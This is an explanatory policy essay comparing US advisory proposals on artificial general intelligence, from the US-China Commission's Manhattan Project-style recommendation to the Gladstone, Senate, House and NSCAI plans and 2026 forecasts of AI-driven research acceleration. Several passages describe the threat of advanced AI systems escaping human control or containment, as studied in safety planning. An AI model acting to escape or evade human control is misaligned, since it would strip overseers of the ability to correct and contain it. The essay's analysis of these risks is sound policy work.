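# Government recommendations on national mobilisation for artificial general intelligence

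## What did the US-China Commission recommend in 2024, and what weight does its advice carry?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that advises the US Congress, urged Congress to fund a national programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret Second World War programme in which the US Army, with university scientists and industrial firms, built the first atomic bombs. The Washington Times (2024) described the Manhattan Project as a "crash project", and people who invoke it mean roughly that kind of effort, with a single goal pursued in a hurry and almost regardless of cost.

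Such a programme is a mobilisation, in which a government uses public money, contracts and legal priority to direct a country's firms, people and materials towards one national goal. The Commission could suggest a mobilisation, but only Congress and the president could order one.

### An adviser without powers

The Commission is an advisory body that recommends policy but cannot make law or spend programme money. Congress created it on 30 October 2000, around the time it was debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade relations. Michael Kuiken, one of the Commission's 12 members, said in a podcast interview, ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*, that Congress approved those measures but wanted someone to watch both China and the executive branch. Leaders of both parties in Congress choose the members. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, appointed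 Kuiken, who had been his national security adviser. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, appointed Leland Miller, who runs the research firm China Beige Book.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes its job, on the page presenting its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024), as monitoring and investigating how trade and economic ties with China affect US national security, reporting on this every year, and recommending laws or administrative action where appropriate. It usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report of about 800 pages. For the 2024 report, it held six public hearings, heard from 59 expert witnesses and made 32 recommendations, according to the letter to congressional leaders that opens the executive summary, *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commissioners also travelled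 to Taiwan and Japan and received briefings from government agencies, some of them classified. All 12 voted to approve the report.

Congress doesn't have to act on any of the 32 recommendations, so the Commission's influence depends on members of Congress taking up its ideas. In the ChinaTalk interview, Kuiken credited the Commission with the idea behind the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies, which had not passed when he spoke. He also mentioned the screening of US investment in China, but said that ideas of this sort came either from the Commission or from members of Congress. Miller added that Congress had still not given investment screening a lasting basis in law. Both men were describing their own institution, so they may overstate its influence. Still, the Commission's reports can lead to bills, though this can take years.

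Kuiken and Miller also said that the Commission deliberately looks beyond Congress's immediate business to future problems. An ambitious proposal with no bill attached fits that approach. The AGI proposal is unusual, though, in how little accompanies it.

### The text of the recommendation

The proposal is numbered "I" on the commission's list of ten recommendations. The chair, Robin Cleveland, and the vice chair, Reva Price, wrote in their letter that the commissioners had agreed these ten were the most important for Congress. The commissioners did not rank the ten, though reporters called the first one the top recommendation.

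In a recommendation of about 130 words, the commission called on Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. The recommendation does not mention China or any other rival in the race, or estimate who is ahead.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission defines AGI in one sentence, as systems that at least equal people in every kind of mental work and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". These are two different standards. A system that could do all the mental work people do, about as well as a competent lawyer, chemist or programmer, would meet the first without surpassing the sharpest minds at any task. A system that beat the best living mathematician at mathematics, the best strategist at strategy, and the best person at every other task would be what most researchers call superintelligence.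 The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out this flaw in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report appeared, and concluded that it is unclear what achieving the goal would mean. The ambiguity matters because the programme exists to acquire what the sentence defines. An official could cite it to declare victory at the lower standard or to keep spending for years in pursuit of the higher one. The Commission has not abandoned the definition, and its research staff referred readers back to it in *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper on China's open AI models.

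The Commission recommended two measures to carry out the programme. Congress would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", along with money for "leading artificial intelligence, cloud, and data center companies and others". The work should proceed at a pace and scale "consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority for US defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before all others. The Commission did not specify the items, which could range from AI chips to the electrical transformers that supply data centres.

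The money would therefore go to private companies, and their orders would take priority. The Commission left out most of what a legislator would need to draft a bill. It named no sum and no deadline. It gave the secretary of defense the job of issuing ratings but put no agency in charge of the programme. It set no safety conditions, whether for testing the system or for keeping it under human control. It offered no test of success beyond its two-part definition, and it did not say who would own the result. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in their Reuters report, *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, that the Commission stressed partnership between government and business but gave no specific investment strategies. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, drew up a longer list of open questions in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He asked whether the leading AI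 companies would have to merge, who would choose between their technical approaches, and whether the many foreign nationals on their staffs could keep working.

The Commission usually specifies details instead of leaving them to legislators, so its advisory role does little to excuse the gaps in its AGI recommendation. Recommendation IV in the same U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission summary, on export controls, is much more detailed, though it proposes a far smaller undertaking. It would require the Commerce Department to inform Congress within 30 days of licensing a sale to a blacklisted company. It also calls for a task force with its own budget and staff, which would report to the national security advisor and include people from five listed departments.

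### What commissioners said for it

Jacob Helberg, whom Reuters identified as an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the public case on the day of release. He told Martina and Tong that countries which are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. He also told them that "China is racing towards AGI". The claim about history is general enough to cover steam engines. The claim about China is specific, and Lovely went looking for the evidence behind it in the Commission's report. He found none, asked Helberg for comment, and had received no reply when he published. (What China is in fact doing is a separate question with its own evidence.)

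Helberg had explained more of his reasoning nine months earlier, when he and fellow commissioner Michael Wessel chaired the technology hearing transcribed in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). China has about four times the population of the United States, he argued, so if its output per person equalled America's, its economy would be four times as large, and its military could be too. He concluded that "parity means the West is losing" and that US policy should aim for technological dominance.

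The multiplication is correct, and it gives the smaller country a reason to want a lasting lead in productivity, but it is not enough to justify a Manhattan Project. That would also require that the lead depend on AGI, that AGI be within reach, and that a government programme reach it sooner than the companies already trying. Helberg came close to the first of these claims when he described AI as "a factory for intelligence", a system that can solve any puzzle. That description amounts to AGI, although he did not use the term in his opening statement, and he proposed no programme.

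Wessel told the hearing that the Commission was still "only scratching the surface" on technology and that he hoped the year's work would lead to recommendations. He spoke about supply chains, medicines, batteries and Chinese equipment in US networks.

### A recommendation without a chapter behind it

*U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the technology chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report, repeats the recommendation at the top of its list. The chapter's AI section, where the reasoning would be expected, spends about 26 pages on chips, cloud computing, models, data and the Chinese military's purchases without mentioning AGI. The closing pages on implications for the United States don't mention it either.

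Within days of the report's publication, Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that, as far as he could tell, neither "AGI" nor "Manhattan Project" appears in it outside the recommendation, and Lovely counted a handful of mentions, all in the sections that recommend the programme. The two findings are consistent because the Commission printed the recommendation more than once.

A defender of the proposal could cite the chapter's opening argument that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, especially those that reward the first mover, will tip the balance of power in its favour. But the chapter's findings on AI do not describe an emergency. As of autumn 2024, it judged the United States ahead in most of what AI requires, including advanced chips, computing power and the models themselves, and it quoted the chairman of the Chinese technology company Alibaba as saying that Chinese firms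 were at least two years behind. The policy problems it identified were narrower: Chinese firms renting restricted chips through foreign cloud services, Chinese developers building on freely published American models, and the need to keep reviewing export controls. It also referred to "inefficiencies inherent in [China's] state-directed innovation system", a criticism that fits poorly with a proposal for a state-directed crash programme.

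The chapter gives neither analysis nor reasons for the AGI recommendation, its most ambitious proposal, but it does support the Commission's other recommendations. It has a box on humanoid robots, which accompanies the recommendation to restrict imports of them from China. It devotes pages of analysis each to biotechnology, quantum technology and grid batteries, on which the Commission also recommended action. It also explains the recommendation to keep China-based investors off the boards of US start-ups.

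From this, Ball tentatively concluded that some or all of the report's authors had inserted the text to test reactions to the idea and make it respectable for politicians to discuss. He also thought the passage's prose did not match the rest of the report, citing the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds".

MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, also quoted "usurp" in its report on the release. The executive summary and the technology chapter now use "surpass", as does a copy of Lovely's article archived on 21 November, two days after publication. Either two versions circulated from the start or the Commission corrected the word almost at once. "Usurp" was most likely a slip, since it means to seize power or a position wrongfully, and the change to "surpass" does not alter the proposal.

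The slip is weak evidence that the recommendation had a different author, because the body of the technology chapter also contains careless wording about AI. Lovely listed several errors there: the chapter mentions a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model", and says generative AI can "transmit algorithms into text".

The missing analysis is much better evidence. It suggests that the idea came from outside the research that produced the chapter, but it does not show that anyone added the text late. Miller told ChinaTalk that commissioners drive the agenda while staff do the research, and that staff commonly object when a claim lacks evidence. A proposal that began with one or more commissioners could look exactly like a late insertion even if all 12 had discussed it for months. Helberg's remarks in February show that at least one commissioner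 was already considering similar ideas, but they do not show who wrote the text. Neither Ball nor Lovely reported any inside information about the drafting.

If any witness at the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's February hearing argued for a crash programme to build AGI, the Commission did not include the argument in its chapter. The hearing's three panels covered Chinese information technology products in the United States, military uses of AI and quantum technology, and commercial applications. *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition*, testimony published by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, concerned Chinese investment in AI, the institutions behind it, and Chinese regulation. In the chapter's AI section, the Commission drew on the hearing for a RAND researcher's warning about AI-generated propaganda. Five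 of the 12 commissioners who approved the November report are not among the seven listed in the hearing transcript.

The Commission may have secret evidence for its recommendation. It takes classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex. Cleveland and Price gave as example topics Hong Kong, Taiwan, European views of China, the climate for US businesses in Hong Kong, Chinese overhead surveillance and US-China relations. They did not mention AI, but they did not claim that the list was complete.

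The unanimous vote doesn't show how many of the 12 commissioners would have backed a Manhattan Project for AGI on its own. They voted on the report as a whole, and the letter records no separate vote on the AGI item. A member who cared chiefly about export controls or Taiwan had good reason to approve the whole package. The commissioners did agree to place the AGI item among their ten most important recommendations, so none of them can have overlooked it. Ball, a critic of the proposal, called the Commission "well-respected in Washington". That reputation rests on documented research, but on this one subject the Commission gave Congress a recommendation without the research to support it.

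## What have other government advisers recommended, and how do their goals differ?

Other groups advised the US government on how to handle advanced AI before and after the US-China Commission did. A federal commission published a plan in March 2021. A State Department contractor and a group of senators followed in the first half of 2024, and a House task force reported four weeks after the US-China Commission. Some saw AGI as a danger to contain, some saw it as an open question, and some left it out. None of them proposed that the government race to acquire AGI.

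### Advisers, a contractor and legislators

The body closest in status to the US-China Commission was the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which could also advise but not act. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* describes its 15 members as technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academic leaders. They published 16 chapters of recommendations, along with draft legislation and draft executive orders, so members of Congress could start from a written text. The US-China Commission offered nothing comparable for its AGI programme.

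In November 2022, the State Department commissioned a study of AI's risks from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm founded the year before, according to GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with Jeremie Harris, one of the study's three authors. The resulting plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), followed thirteen months of work and conversations with more than two hundred people. These included officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, staff of cloud companies and AI safety organisations, and contacts, some of them informal, inside the leading AI companies. According to a notice on the plan's first page, the authors' views do not reflect those of the State Department or the US government.

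The other two plans came from groups of legislators, who could vote for their own recommendations but could not commit their chambers to them. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a "roadmap" for Senate committees. The senators wrote it after nine forums with more than 150 experts. The opening forum included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta, and the leaders of several trade unions and civil rights groups.

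The House task force had 24 members, half from each party. Its 273-page report, published on 17 December 2024, contains 66 findings and 85 recommendations. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) summarises the report chapter by chapter. Ghaffari-Tabrizi leads Google's policy work on US federal civilian agencies.

### Four different goals

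The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the government, and above all the armed forces, to use AI. Its *Final Report* (2021) set the Department of Defense the goal of being "AI-ready by 2025". This meant having common digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands digital technology, faster software purchasing, and a design for the network that would connect forces in battle. It also meant giving up weapons that would be of little use in a war fought with AI, and making sure the department's systems worked with those of allies. None of these measures depends on AI becoming as capable as people. The report's executive summary, which covers the whole strategy from drone swarms to patent law, does not mention AGI.

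The same commissioners doubted the kind of comparison that a crash programme relies on. "No comfortable historical reference captures the impact" of AI on national security, they wrote. They said AI was not a single breakthrough like the stealth bomber, and competition over it was not like the space race to the moon. Even electricity was a poor match, they said, though they borrowed Thomas Edison's description of it as "a field of fields". If they were right, AI has no equivalent of the first bomb test or the first moon landing, after which a government can say it has achieved its goal. They did find a precedent for spending. According to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*, they wanted policymakers to invest in the spirit that built the interstate highways in the 1950s. A highway system is also a huge national project, but it has many users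 and no single event marks its completion.

Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired NSCAI, has since put his name to a memo closer to the US-China Commission's view. After NSCAI, he went on to chair a private organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Its six-page memo, *Big Ideas to Ensure America Wins the Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Competition* (2025), appeared two months after the US-China Commission's recommendation. *Big Ideas* calls for "moonshot" programmes to drive AGI innovation, "modeled on past successful efforts like the Manhattan Project".

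A moonshot is a way of organising research, so a person could support one and still think the wider competition is unlike the space race. Still, in four years the emphasis had shifted from spreading AI through government to winning AGI. The memo also recommended "conservative" funding and "cost-effective moves", which fit poorly with the wartime crash programme it invoked. It is a private proposal, and although it appeared close in time to the US-China Commission's advice, that does not show that either influenced the other.

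Harris and colleagues treated AGI as a threat and put it at the centre of their plan. Their goal was to prevent two kinds of catastrophe. The first was weaponisation, in which someone uses an advanced system to cause mass harm, perhaps after stealing it from an American company. The second was loss of control, which they described as a failure of alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend. They wrote that a badly aligned system could become so capable that it "escapes all human efforts to contain its impact".

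They blamed competition for making both dangers worse. Each leading company fears falling behind, so it spends its money and time making its systems more capable and neglects safety and security. They expected the same between countries, and warned that without careful management the rivalry could set off "an AGI arms race" and make deadly accidents and war more likely. Nine months later, the US-China Commission recommended that the United States enter such a race.

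Harris and colleagues agreed with the US-China Commission that AGI would matter enormously to national security and that the US government could not leave it to companies alone. But the Commission wanted the government to fund and speed up development, while Harris and colleagues thought the companies already had too much incentive to hurry. Their view implies that a state-funded race would worsen the problem they were hired to describe.

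The legislators' goals were broader and milder. The senators hoped to harness "the full potential of AI while minimizing the risks", and gave advice on jobs, elections, privacy, copyright, health care and defence. The House task force wanted the United States to keep its lead in AI innovation and have safeguards to protect Americans. Both groups cared about competition with China. Kudrin and colleagues reported that the task force found China had overtaken the United States in AI patent applications, journal publications and journal citations. The task force nevertheless made modest recommendations on national security, calling for more congressional oversight of security-related AI and more AI training for defence staff.

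The House report is a useful comparison because it came out four weeks after the US-China Commission's advice, which had already made headlines, though most of the report must have been written by then. Kudrin and colleagues recorded no recommendation to build or acquire AGI in any of the report's 15 chapters.

### What counted as AGI

Of the four groups, only the contractor offered a working definition of AGI. Harris and colleagues defined it as a system that can "outperform humans across all economic and strategically relevant domains". They gave the example of a system that makes practical long-term plans likely to work in real conditions.

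Harris and colleagues' definition differs from the US-China Commission's in two ways. First, it leaves out abilities that have no economic or strategic value. A system that wrote poor poetry but ran companies and military campaigns better than anyone alive would count as AGI under their definition, though it would fail the Commission's test of equalling people in *all* cognitive domains. Second, it requires the system to outperform people. A system that only matched a competent professional at everything would meet the lower of the Commission's two standards but not Harris and colleagues'. They did not say which humans the system must outperform, so their definition is also open to dispute.

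The vagueness matters less in their plan, however, than in a programme to acquire AGI. Their restrictions would start with the systems that companies were already building, so officials could act without having to decide whether AGI had arrived.

The senators thought nobody was ready to write that definition. They acknowledged "the significant level of uncertainty" over general-purpose systems achieving AGI, and noted that experts did not widely agree on what the term meant or what threshold would count. They therefore asked Senate committees to define AGI better with the help of experts, then assess how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and only then develop a policy based on that analysis.

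Six months later, the US-China Commission recommended the policy without the analysis that the senators had wanted first. The senators had also noted that US intelligence agencies were already monitoring adversaries' AI work, including work on AGI, and had suggested legislation to ensure that the monitoring continued. Congress could act on the senators' proposals without first deciding to enter a race, and the results would help it judge whether a race existed.

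### How much time they thought was left

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) set the firmest dates, which were for military readiness and research spending. Its commissioners thought that China could overtake the United States as the world leader in AI within ten years if trends continued, and that the US armed forces could lose their technical advantage in the same period if they did not adopt AI faster. In their *Final Report Executive Summary*, they dismissed "incremental toggles to federal research budgets" as a response. In 2021 these commissioners felt a strong sense of urgency about China but asked for software, staff and chip factories, so such urgency does not by itself lead to a race for AGI.

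Harris and colleagues argued that action was urgent because all the leading AI companies had openly declared that they intended or expected to reach AGI by the end of the decade or earlier. They added that AI was moving so fast that events could overtake any policy made at the ordinary pace. Their plan therefore begins with steps the executive branch could take within one to three years, before Congress passes any legislation. The permanent legal regime would follow after four years or more.

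Statements from companies are mixed evidence. A company that is raising money has a strong incentive to say that a transformative product is close. Its admissions of danger deserve more trust because they could invite regulation, but they also advertise the product's power. The references in the report's executive summary are also weak. It cites four sources for its opening claim that AI is creating risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction: an earlier survey by the firm that wrote the report, a theoretical paper on why optimal decision-making systems tend to seek power, a 2022 social media post about malicious software by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Senate testimony by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. None documents a catastrophe in progress, and the firm itself called the timescale and degree of the risk "highly uncertain".

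The House task force, which advised Congress within a month of the group that asked for a crash programme, was in much less of a hurry. Its chair, the Republican Jay Obernolte, told reporters that members did not need to agree on every aspect of AI at once. "We think we've got some runway to be able to work through those issues," he said (Axios, *What's next for the House AI report*, 2024). He was talking about disagreements over legislation, not forecasting when AGI would arrive, but he probably would not have said Congress had time if he believed that a rival might soon acquire a system better than people at every task.

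### Money, new offices and licences

NSCAI's plan was close to a mobilisation. The commissioners wanted a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, to write a national technology strategy and ensure agencies carried it out. They asked for a new academy to train digital staff for government, a civilian reserve of technologists, easier immigration for skilled workers, and subsidies to keep American chip-making at least two generations ahead of China's. They also proposed a National Technology Foundation, three times as many national AI research institutes, and a shared stock of cloud computing, test sites and data for researchers. This very large public effort would spread capacity widely instead of concentrating it on one machine.

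The commissioners recommended that the government double its non-defence spending on AI research and development every year until it reached $32 billion a year in 2026. That schedule implies spending of $4 billion in 2023. The government invested $2.9 billion in AI research and development that year, according to the House task force's report as summarised by Kudrin and colleagues. If that total includes some defence research, the shortfall was larger. VentureBeat reported that the commissioners also described an investment of $40 billion as a "modest down payment" and envisaged federal spending on AI in the hundreds of billions.

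In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group urged Congress to reach NSCAI's proposed $32 billion "as soon as possible", and suggested emergency funding to close the gap. NSCAI had proposed the money for research and development, while the senators proposed it for the slightly broader purpose of "AI innovation". Their priorities range from basic science and prize competitions to export-control staff, the modernisation of government computer systems and help for local election offices, so the same sum could fund less research. Neither spending proposal includes a programme to build AGI.

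Advisers can influence lawmakers' goals without securing the money to meet them. Three years after NSCAI reported, leading senators had adopted its proposed funding figure as their own goal, but the money had still not been provided.

One of the senators' ideas does draw on the Manhattan Project. They asked committees to work out when an AI system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, and pointed to the Department of Energy's treatment of "Restricted Data", the legal category that covers nuclear weapons design. They also wanted a method for deciding when, if ever, to control exports of powerful AI systems. Under such a rule, the state could restrict a private company's product without having funded or built it. However, the senators asked only for a framework, and throughout their document they mostly ask committees to "consider", "explore"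 or "review". Kudrin and colleagues noted that critics had complained about the lack of specific legislative proposals.

The House task force was similarly cautious about spending and control. It recommended supporting federal research, forming more partnerships between government and business, making it easier to bring university work to market, and developing better ways to evaluate AI. It did not find restrictions justified for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, but left room for restrictions later. Axios reported that the task force's members had decided against naming specific bills because they disagreed over wording and the effort had become counterproductive.

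Harris and colleagues proposed far more intrusive government powers than any of these groups. Their plan starts with an AI Observatory to keep the government informed, mandatory temporary safeguards for companies, a task force to oversee those safeguards, and export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI. These measures would give agencies time to train staff, agree on warning signs of an AI emergency, write contingency plans and fund research on safety and alignment. Congress would then create a regulator, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, which could write rules and license the development and release of advanced systems. Congress would also set criminal and civil liability for harm and define emergency powers. Finally, the United States would seek an international agency to check that countries followed similar rules, and a joint regime with allies to control the supply chain.

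To decide how strict the controls should be, they proposed using the "AI breakout timeline", the time an actor would need to train a system from scratch that equals the best in existence. Planners would work out how many months of warning the government needs to respond to a new threat, and the regulator would set its limits so that nobody could catch up faster than that. In their worked example, the target is 18 months to train an equivalent of GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in March 2023, even under worst-case assumptions.

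This measure gives Harris and colleagues a partial answer to the objection that limits at home would hand the lead to China, because chip controls lengthen a rival's breakout time too. An actor with fewer chips takes longer to train the same model. But training also gets faster as chips and methods improve, so a limit that guarantees a breakout time of 18 months one year may guarantee much less the next. They expected regulators to keep updating their thresholds. They also conceded that too much regulation could harm innovation and competitiveness, and that some of their recommendations might be flawed.

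### Safety conditions

Harris and colleagues put safety before progress. Under their proposal, a company that could not satisfy the regulator would not get a licence to continue. They called the approach "defense in depth", meaning several overlapping controls, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

NSCAI's commissioners valued safety because they wanted people to use AI. They argued that if systems failed or behaved unpredictably, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them and Congress would not pay for them. They therefore asked for better testing, more research on reliability and senior officials in each agency responsible for the proper use of AI. They thought a global ban on autonomous weapons was neither feasible nor in American interests, but they wanted the United States to affirm publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and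 to seek the same promise from Russia and China. These recommendations set conditions on how the government uses AI, and the executive summary contains no conditions on how capable a system developers may build.

The senators addressed development more directly. They encouraged companies to test their systems in detail and not to release any that fell short of industry standards. They also asked committees to work out when it would be justified to require an evaluation before release, and to base any regulation on what a system can do instead of on its size or the computing power used to train it. The senators did not draft such a rule, but one could in principle cover AGI, since it would tighten as systems became more capable.

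The House task force concentrated on harms that AI was already causing or could soon cause, such as biased decisions, fraud and fake sexual images. It wanted people to stay involved in significant decisions. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed the report but thought this focus too narrow. In *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force’s Landmark Report*, it complained that the word "catastrophic" appears only once in 273 pages, in a footnote, and that the task force did not discuss AI systems escaping human control. It also objected that the task force implicitly assumed AI could never coach terrorists in building chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

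The omission is striking because Harris and colleagues had delivered a plan devoted to these dangers ten months earlier. However, a word count is a crude measure, and the task force did support human control of nuclear weapons. Each branch of government was getting its own advice, and the different groups of advisers did not have to respond to one another.

### How unusual a race to AGI is

| Body and status | Goal | Definition of AGI | Urgency | Main request to the state | Safety conditions |
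|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, adviser (March 2021) | Adopt AI and stay ahead of China | None in its executive summary | Military AI-ready by 2025 | $32 billion a year for non-defence research by 2026; White House council | Reliable systems; humans authorise nuclear weapons |
| Harris and colleagues, contractor (February 2024) | Prevent weaponisation and loss of control | Outperforms humans in all economic and strategic domains | First steps within 1–3 years | Licensing regulator, export controls, international agency | Safeguards before development continues |
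| Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, legislators (May 2024) | Gain the benefits and limit the risks | Asks committees to write one | Funding "as soon as possible" | At least $32 billion a year; study AGI | Testing; rules based on capabilities |
| US-China Commission, adviser (November 2024) | Race to and acquire AGI | Equals people in all domains; surpasses the best at every task | A race, with no date | Multiyear contracts and DX ratings | None |
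| House task force, legislators (December 2024) | Keep the US lead, with safeguards | None reported by Kudrin and colleagues | "Some runway" | Research support, oversight, training | Human involvement in significant decisions |

Only the US-China Commission recommended making the acquisition of AGI a state goal. It was also the only body to attach no safety conditions, though it sought the most powerful technology. The two other groups that dealt directly with AGI wanted to control it or study it first.

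The table does not measure how much support the idea has among advisers. NSCAI reported in 2021, before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI familiar to politicians, so its silence on the idea is weak evidence of what its members would have recommended in 2024. The later memo from Schmidt's organisation suggests that some of them might have changed their minds. All five bodies are also American. Governments without leading AI companies of their own face a different choice, and their advisers may have set other goals.

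## What is the national-security case for mobilising, and does it hold?

The US-China Commission told Congress to race to AGI but did not argue for it. Other people have made the argument at length, and it has six premises:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. AGI would give a country a decisive military or economic advantage.
3. The first country to have AGI could keep that advantage.
4. A rival may get there first.
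5. Private companies alone will not secure the lead.
6. A state programme would.

Anyone who accepts all six claims has a strong reason to want a mobilisation. The case depends heavily on the advantage being "decisive", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on every rival. That is far more than a better air force or a faster-growing economy. Whether a rival may get there first depends mostly on what China is doing, but readers can test the other five claims without settling that.

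### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known source of the argument is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) recommended the essay as a digest of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying, but warned that he relied on "lots of speculation and projection".

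In the chapter *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the United States would have some form of state AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compared it to the Department of Defense's relationship with Boeing, and did not think it required the army to take over the laboratories. He expected the leading AI companies to merge more or less voluntarily and perhaps form a joint venture with cloud companies and the government. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls this "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history", but Aschenbrenner's description is closer to defence contracting, which is also roughly what the Commission recommended.

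He said his main claim was descriptive, that the government will step in whether people want it to or not. A forecast that governments will do something is no reason for them to do it, but he also gave reasons. He argued that a company cannot withstand the full effort of Chinese intelligence, and that chief executives should not command what he expected to be the most powerful weapon in existence. He also argued that competing companies will not slow down for safety unless their rivals do too, and that only a government can assemble allies and stop other states from building their own systems. He wanted the lead partly to allow for caution, since a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could pause for six months to check its systems and still be in front.

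The Commission's recommendation came five months after the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a programme, mentions both and adds that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so the idea could have reached a commissioner by many routes. Aschenbrenner expected Washington to start asking around 2026 or 2027 whether it needed an AGI Manhattan Project, so the question came up sooner than he predicted.

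The case is stronger if it treats AGI by 2030 as a serious possibility rather than a confident prediction. If the first state to have AGI could permanently disarm all the others, no later effort could make up for coming second. Secure sites, power plants and vetted staff take years to put in place, so a government that waits for proof will start too late. Mobilisation is then a kind of insurance, and its premises only have to be likely enough to justify the expense.

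### How soon AGI could arrive

Forecasters in 2026 gave dates for advanced AI that were more than twenty years apart. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, announced that all six of them thought a superhuman AI researcher likely to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *2027*, a personal newsletter by therandomarchivist, reports that one of their extrapolations gave a 65% chance by the end of that year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October that he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the experts on a panel when AGI would arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. Their median answer was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*.

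Their definitions of AGI varied. The AI Futures researchers meant a system that can do all of a company's coding and has the research judgement of the best human AI researcher. Such a system might still be very bad at other work, such as diplomacy. The panel used a broader standard, requiring a system to be better than the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times what a person costs. Hassabis wants the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a system only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicted "AGI 2027", and Lee objected that without a definition nobody will be able to judge whether the prediction was right.

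The automated AI researcher is the milestone that matters for the security argument, because the most dramatic claims about sudden and lasting leads all involve AI that improves AI. The panel's 2050 date is therefore less reassuring than it looks.

The best measurement of this process comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR examined internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On the company's own index of test scores, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in computing power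 did not explain it.

The evidence for this acceleration has several limits. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they still use AI mainly as an assistant. METR disclosed at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Zvi Mowshowitz conceded in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider who looks only at released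 models can still argue that the pace has not changed apart from one jump, though he thinks the unreleased models refute this.

METR's result and the AI Futures forecast are also not independent evidence, since the forecasters moved their date forward chiefly because of METR's findings. METR measured how fast AI is improving, but nobody knows how much more it must improve to reach artificial general intelligence.

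Other measurements from the autumn are just as hard to turn into a date. OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement. In one test, Astra did useful engineering on a small problem, rewriting the training procedure for a small language model and cutting the training time by about 43% on average. On TasteVal, a test of whether AI can judge which experiments are worth running, Therandomarchivist reports that performance doubled every three months on one measure and every 14.6 months on a stricter one. Over a year, the faster rate gives a 16-fold improvement and the slower one less than twofold.

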